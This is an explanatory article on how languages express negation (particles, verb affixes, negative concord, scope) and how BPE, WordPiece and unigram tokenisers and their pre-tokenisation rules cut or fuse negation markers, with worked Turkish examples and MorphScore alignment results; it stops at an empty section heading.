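# Tokenisation, morphology and negation across languages

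## How do languages say "not", and what would it mean for a tokeniser to preserve it?

A tokeniser is a program that prepares text for a language model by cutting it into tokens. Each token is a word, part of a word, a character or a byte from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenisers learn where to cut from the statistics of letter sequences, without any grammar, so a cut can fall in the middle of a meaningful part of a word.

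Negation turns a statement into its denial. English usually does this with the separate word "not", while many other languages do it inside the verb. In Czech, *vím* means "I know" and *nevím* means "I don't know". The only difference is the prefix *ne-*, which a tokeniser may separate from the verb, leave joined to the letters that follow, or split in two.

Losing a negation reverses what a sentence claims, which is a more serious error than losing a detail such as a plural ending. *Annotation of negation cues and their scope* (Morante, Schrauwen and Daelemans, 2011) describes a hypothetical program that collects facts from papers about malaria. One of the papers calls it "unlikely" that a patient's original infection was with a drug-resistant strain, and a program that misses the *un-* records the opposite.

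### Morphemes and types of language

A morpheme is the smallest piece of a word that carries meaning or grammar. In the textbook chapter *Words and Tokens*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) separate the morphemes of an English sentence with hyphens: "Doc work-ed care-ful-ly wash-ing the glass-es". In "worked", "work" is the root and "-ed" is an affix, a morpheme that attaches to a stem. The stem can already contain an affix, as "careful" does in "carefully". Prefixes go before the stem and suffixes go after it, and some languages add one of each at the same time.

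Inflectional affixes, such as the past-tense "-ed", do regular grammatical work and have predictable meanings. Derivational affixes, such as English *un-*, make new words, often with meanings that can't be predicted from the parts. A particle is a short, separate word with a grammatical job, such as "not". A clitic falls between an affix and a particle because it acts like a word in the grammar but attaches to a neighbouring word, like the "'ve" in "I've".

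Languages differ in how many morphemes they pack into a word. An early count by the linguist Joseph Greenberg, reproduced by Jurafsky and Martin, gives about 1.1 morphemes per word for Vietnamese, 1.7 for English and 3.7 for Greenlandic. Vietnamese and Chinese are isolating languages, in which most words are close to a single morpheme. Languages also differ in how clearly the morphemes within a word are separated. Turkish is agglutinative, which means it strings affixes together with fairly clear boundaries between them. Russian is fusional, which means a single affix can express several grammatical features at once. The *-om* of *stolom* ("table") marks the instrumental case, the singular and the noun's declension, and it can't be split into a separate part for each. Czech, a related language, is also fusional.

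Hebrew and Arabic build many words by combining a root of consonants with a pattern of vowels and affixes. The University of Notre Dame's *Words* (2023), a set of course notes, illustrates this with the Hebrew root *k-t-b*, whose consonants change a little in pronunciation: *katav* "he wrote", *hixtiv* "he dictated", *mixtav* "a letter". A tokeniser can only divide a string into consecutive pieces, so it cannot keep the root as one token where the pattern interrupts it. Ordinary Hebrew spelling omits most vowels, which removes some of these interruptions from the written word but also makes some different words look alike.

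Jurafsky and Martin warn that these types are tendencies, and that one language can use several systems. Negation bears them out.

### Where the "not" sits

Dryer's *Negative Morphemes*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, sorts 1,157 languages by how they negate a plain declarative clause.

| Negation marker | Languages | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | 502 | 43% | English *not* |
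| Affix on the verb | 395 | 34% | Czech *ne-* |
| Two markers together | 119 | 10% | Izi (Nigeria), a prefix and a suffix |
| Separate word, unclear whether particle or verb | 73 | 6% | Maori *kaahore* |
| Auxiliary verb | 47 | 4% | Finnish *en* "I don't" |
| Sometimes a word, sometimes an affix | 21 | 2% | Rama (Nicaragua) |

So in at least a third of these languages, the ordinary "not" is part of a word. The true share is somewhat higher, because some of the 119 languages with two markers also use affixes, and Dryer does not count these separately. The table counts each language once, regardless of how many speakers or how much text it has. It also covers only the negation of clauses, so English counts as a particle language despite the negative affixes in "unclear" and "effortless".

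Dryer knows of no language that negates a clause purely by changing the word order or the intonation. Negation always involves a morpheme, so the text nearly always contains something for a tokeniser to keep or break. Engenni, a Nigerian language, is a possible exception. According to Dryer's *Order of Negative Morpheme and Verb*, its only marker of negation is a high tone on the verb, which reaches a tokeniser only if the spelling shows tone.

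The isolating languages look easiest. Vietnamese puts the separate word *không* before the verb (Dryer, *Vietnamese / Order of Negative Morpheme and Verb*) and writes it with a space on either side. Chinese also has a separate marker, 不 (*bù*), but is written without spaces, so a tokeniser can join it to the next character. *Neural networks for cross-lingual negation scope detection* (Fancellu, Lopez and Webber, 2018) gives the example 这件衣服不贵, "this dress is not expensive", which translates an English sentence that said, without negation, that the dress was cheap.

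French puts one negative particle on each side of the verb, as in *je ne vois pas la lune*, "I do not see the moon". Dryer still codes it as having a single particle, because colloquial French drops the *ne* and negates with *pas* alone. Hebrew builds its verbs by interleaving consonants and vowels, but it negates them with a separate word, *lo*, as in *lo katav*, "he did not write".

Czech marks negation with the prefix *ne-*, and separate negating particles are rare. Universal Dependencies is a project that annotates grammar across many languages, and the Czech page of its *Polarity* guideline pairs *přišel* "he came" with *nepřišel* "he did not come", and *rozumný* "wise" with *nerozumný* "unwise". The prefix occasionally attaches to nouns too, as in *plavec* "swimmer" and *neplavec* "non-swimmer". English uses "not" for verbs and prefixes for adjectives, and an archived Universal Dependencies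 guideline, *Negative*, notes that the English prefixes are less productive than *ne-*. For example, English uses *un-* in "unwise" but *im-* in "improbable".

Turkish verbs take a negative suffix, *-me-* or *-ma-* depending on the vowels of the stem. The Turkish page of Universal Dependencies' *Polarity* contrasts *okuyacak* "he or she will read" with *okumayacak* "he or she will not read". Turkish also has a separate word, *değil*, mainly for clauses without an ordinary verb, as in *Ali doktor değil*, "Ali is not a doctor".

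The suffix also changes form. Linglib's *Turkish Negation Fragment*, a page from an academic code library, lists forms of *gel-* "come". In the past tense, *gel-di* regularly becomes *gel-me-di*. In the progressive, the suffix loses its vowel, so *gel-iyor* becomes *gel-m-iyor* and only the consonant *-m-* marks negation. In the aorist, a tense for habits and general truths, the ending next to the marker changes too, from *gel-ir* to *gel-me-z*. These are everyday forms. *Bilmiyorum*, "I don't know", comes first among the negated verbs that Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* lists for a Turkish-German corpus. The same list includes *etmeye*, "to do", probably by mistake, because the *-me-* there normally turns a verb into a noun and is unrelated to negation.

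A language's morphological type is therefore a poor guide to how easily its "not" can be separated from the verb. Czech is fusional, but its *ne-* separates cleanly from the front of the verb. Turkish is the textbook example of a language with clear morpheme boundaries, yet its negative marker can shrink to an *m* with other morphemes on both sides. Position also matters, because a prefix at the start of a word has one boundary for the tokeniser to find, while a suffix followed by a tense ending has two. Of the 1,325 languages in Dryer's chapter on order, 162 normally use a negative prefix and 202 a suffix, while 525 use a separate word before the verb and 171 use one after it. Dolakha Newar, spoken in Nepal, inserts the marker into longer verb stems, so *mā* is in the middle of *limāŋa*, "not walk".

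These categories rest partly on convention. Dryer treats "didn't" as a negative word because *n't* attaches to the auxiliary and never to the main verb, and he also counts clitics as words. In *Negative morpheme types*, Haspelmath and Michaelis apply a version of his scheme in another language atlas, and they concede that affixes and particles are hard to tell apart and that their own criteria are inconsistent. A tokeniser works on characters and spaces, so in tokenisation "didn't" has more in common with *nepřišel* than the table suggests.

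### What the "not" applies to

Finding the negation marker leaves open what it negates. Fancellu and colleagues define negation scope as the set of words whose meaning the marker affects (research on scope calls the marker the cue). Here is their example, with the marker in bold and the scope in italics:

*You* must **not** *drive* because it is dangerous.

The "because" clause is outside the scope of "not", since the danger is real. "Must" is also outside it, since you are obliged not to drive.

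Morante and colleagues offer a practical test for scope, which is to rephrase the sentence with "it is not the case that". They apply it to a line from a Sherlock Holmes story that begins "We did not drive up to the door" and goes on to say that the party got out near a gate. It is not the case that they drove up to the door, but they did get out near the gate, so the second half of the sentence is out of scope. The exact boundaries of the scope again depend on the rules used. Morante and colleagues include the subject of a negated verb, whereas BioScope, an earlier corpus of biomedical texts, leaves it out.

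When the marker is an affix, its scope begins inside the word. It always includes the morpheme the affix attaches to and may extend further. Morante and colleagues analyse "Watson was imprudent" in the same way as "Watson was not prudent", with *im-* as the marker and the rest of the clause as its scope. In "I will take an unpleasant remembrance back to London", the scope is only "pleasant remembrance", since the speaker will still take something back. In "carelessness", it is only "care". If a tokeniser keeps "imprudent" whole, or splits it into "imp" and "rudent", the boundary between the marker and what it negates falls inside a token.

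Spelling alone does not show whether a word contains a negation marker. "Unspoken" means "understood without words", not simply "not spoken", and Morante and colleagues do not count its *un-* as negation, nor the *dis-* in "disappear". Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, mention "deserve", where *de-* does not negate "serve". A tokeniser that split off every *un-*, *dis-* and *de-* would produce false markers along with real ones.

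Counting the markers doesn't give the number of negations either. "Nobody came" in Czech is *nikdo nepřišel*, literally "nobody didn't come", which uses two negative words to express one negation. Linguists call this negative concord. In *Negation in Universal Dependencies*, Findlay and Haug (2025) compare the Spanish *no hizo nada*, "did nothing", with the English "We didn't see nobody", in which the two negatives cancel for speakers of standard English.

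The same paper has a pair of sentences in which the scope of the negation differs, although the marker and its position are the same. "Jason didn't eat the porridge because he had already eaten" means that he didn't eat it, and the "because" clause gives the reason. "Jason didn't eat the porridge because he was hungry" most plausibly means that he did eat it, but for some other reason. Readers infer the scope from what they know about hunger and meals, and no way of splitting "didn't" into tokens could supply that knowledge.

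### Three meanings of "preserve"

Preserving negation can mean that a tokeniser makes the negation marker a token of its own. Truong and colleagues test for this in English words with negative affixes. They count a word as correctly segmented if the affix matches one of the tokens, under-segmented if the affix appears only within a longer token, and over-segmented otherwise. The tokeniser of BERT, an early language model from Google, correctly cuts "anticlinal" into "anti", "clin" and "al". GPT-4's tokeniser produces "antic", "l" and "inal", which is under-segmented because the first token joins *anti-* to the *c* of the stem. Llama 2's produces "ant", "ic", "l" and "inal", which is over-segmented because no token contains the whole prefix.

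A broader meaning is that all the cuts fall on morpheme boundaries, whichever morphemes they separate. Researchers call the degree to which this happens morphological alignment. It often goes together with an intact marker, but it doesn't have to. Take Turkish *gelmedi*, "did not come", with the morphemes *gel-me-di*, and four invented ways to cut it:

| Tokens | Is *-me-* its own token? | Are all cuts on morpheme boundaries? |
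|---|---|---|
| gel, me, di | yes | yes |
| ge, l, me, di | yes | no |
| gelme, di | no | yes |
| gelm, edi | no | no |

By Truong and colleagues' test, "gelme, di" is under-segmented and "gelm, edi" is over-segmented, while "ge, l, me, di" passes even though it breaks the verb. A word left whole, such as "unhappy" as a single token, is similar to "gelme, di" because it has no misplaced cut but no separate marker either. Studies that measure alignment can therefore rank the same tokenisers differently from studies that measure intact markers, without contradicting them.

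In some languages negation cannot have its own token because it is fused with other meanings. Rumu, spoken in Papua New Guinea, has a verb suffix *-moi* that means both "not" and "future". The Hausa word *bàn* combines negation with the first person singular and completed action. At best, a tokeniser can keep such forms whole.

In the most demanding sense, preserving "not" means that the model works out what is negated. No tokeniser can do this, because scope is a relation between words that the model has to build from the whole sentence. Findlay and Haug make a parallel argument about hand-made grammatical annotation. Universal Dependencies labels individual words as negative, and they argue that even flawless labels of this kind would be inadequate, because the labels record the form of a word but not which predicate is negated. They propose adding a label to the negated predicate itself.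 Similarly, a "ne" token at the front of a Czech verb shows only that a negation is present and roughly where it is.

The tokeniser does control how plainly the marker shows. If *ne-* is always the same token, every negated Czech verb gives the model the same signal, including verbs that are rare in its training text. If the marker is merged into tokens such as "gelm" in one Turkish verb and "bilm" in another, the model has to learn separately that each one contains a "not".

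## How does a tokeniser decide where to cut a word?

Developers build the tokeniser before they train the language model. They run an algorithm over a large sample of text to produce a vocabulary of a chosen size, which then stays fixed. Hand-written rules first split new text into chunks, most of them single words, and the learned vocabulary then determines how each chunk breaks into tokens. The model receives an ID number for each token and no direct information about the letters inside it.

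Nearly all of these vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, WordPiece or the unigram tokeniser. All three algorithms work from the frequencies of letter strings, so whether a negative affix gets its own token depends on how often it and its neighbours appear in the sample.

### Byte-pair encoding

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began in 1994 as a way to compress files. It replaced the most frequent pair of adjacent bytes with a single unused byte, then did the same again. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to translation systems, which at the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not handle the rest. Their version starts with every word split into characters and repeats two steps:

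1. Count every pair of adjacent symbols, weighting each word by how often it occurs.
2. Join the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it appears, and add that symbol to the vocabulary.

The final vocabulary contains the original characters plus one new symbol per merge, so the number of merges is the only setting to choose.

Take an invented Turkish corpus of three words: *geldi* "came" 10 times, *gelmedi* "did not come" 6 times and *gelmek* "to come" 8 times. (Sennrich and colleagues also mark the end of each word with a special symbol, which this example leaves out.)

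| Merge | Count | geldi | gelmedi | gelmek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | g e l d i | g e l m e d i | g e l m e k |
| 1. g + e | 24 | ge l d i | ge l m e d i | ge l m e k |
| 2. ge + l | 24 | gel d i | gel m e d i | gel m e k |
| 3. d + i | 16 | gel di | gel m e di | gel m e k |
| 4. m + e | 14 | gel di | gel me di | gel me k |
| 5. gel + me | 14 | gel di | gelme di | gelme k |

The pair "e + l" ties for most frequent at the first merge, and "gel + m" ties at the fourth, but the program produces "gel", "di" and "gelme" after five merges however it breaks the ties.

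After the fourth merge, the tokeniser cuts *gelmedi* as a linguist would, into stem, negation and past tense. The fifth merge joins the first two pieces into a new token, "gelme". In *gelmedi* this token contains the negative suffix *-me-*, but in *gelmek* the same two letters begin the infinitive ending *-mek*, which is unrelated to negation. *Gelme* is also a word by itself, meaning either "don't come" or "coming". A model therefore has to use the surrounding tokens to determine whether "gelme" is negative.

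More merges don't correct the cut. The sixth joins "gel" and "di", the seventh completes *gelmek* and the eighth completes *gelmedi*. Each of the three words is then a single token.

To cut a word that was not in the corpus, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the learned merges in their original order. *Ekmedi*, "did not sow", becomes "e", "k", "me", "di", with the negative suffix "me" as a separate token. The same tokeniser does not separate the suffix in a common verb. The tie does matter here, because if the fourth merge had been "gel + m", the vocabulary would contain no "me", and *ekmedi* would become "e", "k", "m", "e", "di".

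The method's purpose was to build new words from known parts. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example in which a tokeniser trained on "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" cuts the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er". They knew that not every piece would be meaningful, and they expected no benefit from pieces that can't be translated separately.

### WordPiece

WordPiece, the algorithm behind BERT's tokeniser, also builds tokens by merging pairs, but it chooses them differently. It picks the pair whose merger most increases the likelihood of the training text, as Truong and colleagues describe it. A common version of the rule divides the frequency of the pair by the frequencies of its parts:

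score(a, b) = count(ab) / (count(a) × count(b))

The division lowers the score of pairs that are frequent only because their parts are frequent. In the Turkish corpus, "g + e" occurs 24 times, but *e* occurs 38 times, so the score is 24 / (24 × 38), or about 0.026. The letters *d* and *i* occur 16 times each, always together, so their score is 16 / (16 × 16), or about 0.063. WordPiece therefore merges *d* and *i* first, forming the past-tense ending "di".

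WordPiece's next merge is worse, because it joins the last letter of the stem to the first letter of the negative suffix. It picks "l + m" because every *m* in the corpus follows an *l*, which gives the pair a score of 14 / (24 × 14), or about 0.042. The third merge produces "ldi", which straddles another morpheme boundary. A corpus of three words exaggerates the problem, because in real Turkish text *m* follows many different letters. But the example shows that two letters can be strongly associated without belonging to the same morpheme.

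WordPiece also cuts new words differently from BPE, which replays its merges. BERT's tokeniser instead takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the word, then the longest that matches what remains, and so on. If both "gel" and "gelme" are in the vocabulary, it always takes "gelme" over "gel" as the first piece of *gelmedi*.

### The unigram tokeniser

The unigram tokeniser works in the opposite direction, by shrinking a very large set of candidate tokens. It estimates a probability for each candidate from the training text, then discards those whose removal least reduces the probability of the text as a whole. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

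To cut a word, it compares all the possible ways of dividing it into tokens. The score of each division is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂) × … × P(tₙ)

The division with the highest score wins. Suppose the probabilities are 0.3 for "gel", 0.1 for "me", 0.2 for "di" and 0.04 for "gelme" (invented figures, with the remaining probability spread over other tokens). *Gelmedi* then has two main candidates:

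- "gel", "me", "di": 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006
- "gelme", "di": 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008

The tokeniser picks the fused version because "gelme" has a probability of 0.04, while "gel" followed by "me" has a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Both versions contain "di", so it doesn't affect the choice. The tokeniser would pick the correct split if the probability of "gelme" fell below 0.03, or if that of "me" rose above about 0.133, as it might in a corpus where many other verbs take the same suffix.

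The formula treats tokens as independent, and each additional token multiplies the score by a number below one. Extra cuts therefore lower the score unless the pieces are very common. A negative suffix is often common enough, but a frequent verb fused with its suffix can still be more common than the product of the parts' probabilities would predict.

The unigram tokeniser can, however, treat *gelmedi* and *gelmek* differently. If its vocabulary also includes "mek" with probability 0.03 and "k" with probability 0.05, splitting *gelmek* into "gel" and "mek" scores 0.009, while "gelme" and "k" scores 0.002. The tokeniser therefore keeps the infinitive ending whole, even though it doesn't separate the negative suffix in *gelmedi*. In the BPE example, the merge that produced "gelme" applied to both words because BPE never goes back to compare alternatives.

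In Truong and colleagues' comparison, the unigram tokenisers of two older models, XLNet and ALBERT, cut "anticlinal" the same way as BERT's WordPiece tokeniser, keeping *anti-* intact.

SentencePiece is often mentioned alongside these algorithms, but it is a software package that can train either a BPE or a unigram tokeniser. It treats the space as an ordinary symbol, so it can process text without first dividing it into words. Published descriptions of tokenisers are not always reliable. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of fourteen tokenisers, notes that Google's paper on Gemma 2 describes a unigram tokeniser while the published implementation specifies BPE.

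### Rules that come before the learned cuts

Most tokenisers first split text into chunks using fixed rules, a step called pre-tokenisation. The rules are usually regular expressions, which are patterns that describe strings of characters. As Meister (2026) explains in *TokEval*, a set of measures for evaluating tokenisers, the learned algorithm then works inside each chunk separately, so no token can extend past the edge of a chunk.

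The most important rule splits text at spaces, so English "not", French *pas* and Vietnamese *không* never merge with the words around them, however often they appear together. The rules don't separate affixes, so Czech *nevím* and Turkish *gelmedi* each start as a single chunk, and frequency alone determines whether and where they are cut.

Most rules attach the space to the word that follows it, so a prefix such as the *ne-* of Czech *nevím* has one form after a space and another after an opening bracket. It also has a capitalised form at the start of a sentence. A tokeniser that always separated the prefix would still need several tokens for it. Turkish *-me-* avoids this complication because it is always inside the word.

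### Contractions, clitics and fused negators

English contractions have rules of their own. GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, uses a pattern that splits off *'s*, *'d*, *'m*, *'t*, *'ll*, *'ve* and *'re*. "We'll" becomes "we" and "'ll", and no amount of training data can make it a single token. BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, has no such rule, so its vocabulary can include "we'll" whole. The rules that Altıntaş and colleagues catalogue have the following effect on "didn't":

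| Rules | Chunks | Some tokenisers that use them |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | didn / ' / t | multilingual BERT |
| GPT-2 and GPT-4 | didn / 't | GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 |
| GPT-4o | didn't | GPT-4o |
| BLOOM | didn't | BLOOM |

The GPT-2 and GPT-4 rules split *n't*, the negative morpheme in "didn't". They keep the *n* with "did", so no token can ever contain *n't*, and the best result still available is "did", "n", "'t". From "won't", the rules produce "won", which looks like the past tense of "win". A rule written for English therefore over-segments these negation markers, even though English is one of the best-resourced languages.

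GPT-4o's pattern keeps the same endings attached to the preceding word. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) notes that "can't" therefore stays in one chunk, and the learned merges then determine whether it becomes one token or several. The rule covers only the straight apostrophe. A curly one, as in "didn’t", makes the chunk break after "didn", so the same negation can reach the model in different forms. Meister inferred the rules of Anthropic's Claude models by sending test strings to a token-counting service, and the resulting approximation handles both kinds of apostrophe.

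Other languages put apostrophes in other places. French shortens *ne* to *n'* before a vowel, as in *n'est pas*, "is not". *Peek2* (2026) analyses the pattern that Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 share with earlier OpenAI models. It reports that the rule for words takes in one preceding character that isn't a letter or a number. The rule therefore cuts *n'est* into "n" and "'est", attaching the apostrophe to the verb and leaving only *n* as the negative particle, although *pas* is still a separate word.

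Meister tested rule sets designed to handle apostrophes in several languages. One lets an apostrophe attach to the start of a chunk, for French, Italian and Catalan forms such as *l'arbre*, "the tree". Another also keeps a final apostrophe with its word, for Maltese *ta'*, "of".

In Turkish, an apostrophe separates a name from its case ending, as in *Ankara'da*, "in Ankara". A pattern meant to match the English *'d* in "I'd" also matches the *'d* here, whatever letter follows. GPT-4's rules therefore produce "Ankara", "'d" and "a", while GPT-4o's produce "Ankara'd" and "a", and both split the ending *-da*. Turkish negation is unaffected because *-me-* is written without an apostrophe.

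Chinese has the opposite problem, since it has no spaces to stop a token from growing. *Peek2* points out that the rule for words usually picks out a single word in Latin script, but takes in a whole stretch of a sentence in East Asian scripts. The separate negator 不 can then merge with whatever often follows it. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) found such merges when they studied negation in six open models in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*. They wanted to record each model's internal state at the negated word, but some tokens, such as 不高 "not tall", combined that word with the negator, so they had to record the state at the combined token.

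If a negation marker should be its own token, 不高 is under-segmented, just like "gelme". But merging 不 with the next character isn't always harmful. 不过 usually means "however", so a tokeniser that always separated 不 would introduce a false negation there.

### Characters the vocabulary lacks

The Turkish corpus above contains no letter *b*, so a tokeniser trained on it cannot represent *bilmedi*, "did not know". Real tokenisers have the same problem with rare characters and whole scripts. BERT's tokeniser replaces a word it can't assemble with a single "unknown" token, which also removes any negation inside that word.

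Newer tokenisers avoid this by falling back to bytes. In UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, every character consists of one to four bytes. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a vocabulary that includes all of them can represent any text. GPT-2's method, byte-level BPE, starts from bytes and merges them into longer tokens, so a character without its own token stays split into pieces. SentencePiece can instead add the byte tokens to its vocabulary and use them only for characters the rest of the vocabulary doesn't cover.

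Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, measured how often this happens. They ran three current tokenisers over the same samples of public text and counted the tokens that were single bytes from a broken-up character. These are some of their percentages:

| Language | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.033 |
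| Turkish | 0.007 | 0.037 | 1.14 |
| Chinese (web) | 0.44 | 0.79 | 2.16 |
| Vietnamese | 0.097 | 4.36 | 13.4 |
| Hebrew | 0.22 | 12.3 | 43.9 |
| Amharic | 45.1 | 88.3 | 88.7 |

The differences between columns matter as much as those between rows. Qwen3.8's tokeniser almost never falls back to bytes on Hebrew, but nearly half of the Hebrew tokens from MiniCPM5-2B's tokeniser are fragments of characters. The text is identical, so the difference comes from how well each vocabulary covers Hebrew.

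Having a separate word for negation doesn't guarantee that a language's negatives will be tokenised cleanly. Vietnamese and Hebrew both have one, but a tokeniser can still split some of their text into bytes. The percentages cover all the text, so they don't show whether *không* or *lo* itself is split, and such common words are the most likely to get their own tokens. Negation is at greater risk in Amharic, because verbs typically take a negative prefix *al-* and a suffix *-m*, each letter of the script takes up three bytes, and a cut between bytes can leave a token with only part of a letter.

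### What open models used in 2026

Tokenisers usually combined byte-level BPE with pattern-based rules. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告* (2026), reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, gained popularity faster than any earlier model on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. It also counts more than 170,000 models derived from the Qwen family. Adapting a model normally leaves its tokeniser unchanged, so the choices made for a few vocabularies carry over to many models.

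Zhang and colleagues examined the Qwen, MiniMax and MiniCPM vocabularies in the table. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) tested the others, which date from 2025.

| Model | Vocabulary |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 262,144 |
| Qwen3.8 | 248,077 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 200,061 |
| Llama 4 | 200,000 |
| gpt-oss | 199,998 |
| Mistral 3 | 131,072 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 130,560 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 128,000 |

DeepSeek-3.2, gpt-oss, Llama 4 and Mistral 3 all split text with regular expressions first, while Gemma 3 uses a simpler rule based on spaces. The largest of these models' vocabularies is about five times the size of GPT-2's, which had 50,257 tokens.

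A larger vocabulary has room for more suffixes and more fused words, and in the Turkish example the extra merges went to fused words. A language's share of the vocabulary depends on its share of the training sample. On the same Turkish web text, Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 3.66 bytes per token for Qwen3.8, 2.83 for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and 2.43 for MiniCPM5-2B. Most Turkish letters take one byte, so even Qwen3.8's average token is about half as long as *gelmedi*. Tokens will be longer than average in common verbs and shorter in rare ones.

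One model also relaxed the rule about spaces. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) gives the patterns for a tokeniser trained in two stages. The first stage follows GPT-4o's approach, with English contraction endings attached to the word. The second allows a chunk to include several words and the spaces between them, so that frequent phrases can become single tokens. Under these rules, English "not" can fuse with its neighbour in frequent phrases such as "do not" and "is not", as 不 does in Chinese.

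## How well do tokens match morphemes, and does the match predict performance?

To measure how often tokenisers with real vocabularies cut words in the wrong place, researchers compare the cuts with the boundaries in words whose morphemes are already known. In *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025) extended MorphScore, a tool that makes this comparison, from 22 languages to 70. They then tested whether models perform better where the cuts match the morphemes. They found almost no relation, and the little there was linked closer matches to worse performance.

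### Scoring the cuts in a word

MorphScore's two main numbers are boundary precision, the share of the tokeniser's cuts that fall on a morpheme boundary, and boundary recall, the share of morpheme boundaries where the tokeniser makes a cut.

Arnett and colleagues use the word "books", which consists of "book" and "-s". Suppose a tokeniser produces "boo", "k" and "s". It has made two cuts and only the second is right, so precision is 1/2. The word has one true boundary and the tokeniser found it, so recall is 1/1. Other ways of cutting the word score as follows:

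| Tokens | Cuts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| book, s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| boo, k, s | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| b, o, o, k, s | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| boo, ks | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Recall is the same in the first three rows, even though the third splits the word into single letters. The original MorphScore had the same weakness. It gave a word one point if the tokeniser cut at the true boundary, regardless of any other cuts, and averaged the points. Arnett and colleagues call this measure accuracy. A tokeniser that splits every word into letters gets a perfect score, and in their data accuracy rose strongly with the number of tokens per word. Precision corrects for this because every needless cut lowers it.

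The new version also has a stricter pair of scores, which count whole tokens instead of cuts. If a tokeniser splits "books" into "boo", "k" and "s", only the "s" is a morpheme, so one of the three tokens is correct, and one of the two morphemes ("book" and "s") has a matching token.

A word kept as a single token has no internal boundaries to score. By default, the program skips these words and gives frequent words more weight. It can instead count single-token words as aligned, which generally raises the scores.

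### Where the reference splits come from

The true boundaries come from Universal Dependencies, which lists most words with their dictionary form, such as "launch" for "launched". The program takes the longest stretch of letters that a word shares with its dictionary form as the stem, and treats anything before it as a prefix and anything after it as a suffix. A word therefore has at most three pieces.

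MorphScore works poorly for negation. If the stem of Turkish *gelmedi* is *gel-*, everything after it counts as one suffix, "medi". A tokeniser that produces "gel" and "medi" gets a perfect score, even though "medi" combines the negation with the past tense. A tokeniser that produces "gel", "me" and "di" gives the negation its own token but has a precision of only 1/2. *MoirfEolas and CríochScore* (2026), a study of Irish, reports that other researchers have criticised MorphScore for missing the boundaries between suffixes in languages like Turkish. It also describes a measure for Turkish, suffix recall, that counts each suffix separately.

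MorphScore leaves out most English negative prefixes. "Unhappy" is its own dictionary form, so it counts as a single morpheme and is excluded. "Disagrees" is divided into "disagree" and "s", so a cut after *dis-* counts as an error. For Czech, the outcome depends on whether the corpus lists *nerozumný* "unwise" under *rozumný* "wise" or under itself. A language's MorphScore mainly reflects how well tokens match its regular inflection, so anyone interested in negative affixes has to test them separately, as Truong and colleagues did.

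Arnett and colleagues also removed irregular forms, such as Afrikaans *is*, the present tense of *wees* ("to be"). The two words share only an *s*, so the program would have split *is* into "i" and "s". They built word lists for 86 languages and kept the 70 with at least 100 usable words. These lists range from 131 words for Malayalam to 31,281 for German, and European languages are over-represented.

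According to the paper, the Semitic languages and most isolating languages were excluded at this stage. A scheme of prefix, stem and suffix can't represent the interrupted roots of Arabic and Hebrew, while Vietnamese and Chinese have too few affixes to fill a list. But the appendix lists 4,641 Hebrew words and gives scores for Hebrew and Mandarin. The Hebrew words are presumably those with a plain prefix or ending. Arabic, Amharic and Vietnamese have no scores.

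### The scores of five tokenisers

Averaged over languages, the five tokenisers scored as follows:

| Tokeniser | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| XGLM | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.33 |

These numbers are low. In a nine-letter word with one boundary, a random cut has a one-in-eight chance of hitting it, a precision of 0.125. This is only a rough yardstick because word lengths vary, but four of the five averages are close to it. True precision is somewhat higher for languages such as Turkish, where some of the cuts counted as wrong fall between two suffixes.

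XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta with a unigram tokeniser, had the best precision under every setting that Arnett and colleagues tried. The ranking of the other four depended on the settings.

The averages also hide large differences between languages. Each cell here gives precision, then recall:

| Language | XGLM | Gemma 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.81 / 0.91 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.72 / 0.76 |
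| French | 0.65 / 0.78 | 0.28 / 0.31 | 0.36 / 0.39 |
| Czech | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.17 / 0.41 |
| Turkish | 0.38 / 0.65 | 0.20 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.56 |
| Hebrew | 0.40 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.64 | 0.24 / 1.00 |
| Georgian | 0.23 / 0.42 | 0.06 / 0.21 | 0.11 / 1.00 |

Llama 2 gets perfect recall in Hebrew and Georgian the same way that splitting "books" into "b, o, o, k, s" does. Its vocabulary covers so little of these scripts that it cuts words nearly everywhere, including at every morpheme boundary. In Georgian, about nine in ten of its cuts are wrong, even though it would rank as the best of the three tokenisers on recall alone.

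English is far ahead in all three columns, and French is well behind it even though it has plenty of text on the web. A larger vocabulary doesn't reliably help either. Llama 3's vocabulary is about four times the size of Llama 2's, but Llama 3's precision in English is lower, at 0.58. This may be partly because a larger vocabulary keeps more of the easy words whole, and the default scoring skips words that are kept whole.

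### Alignment and task results

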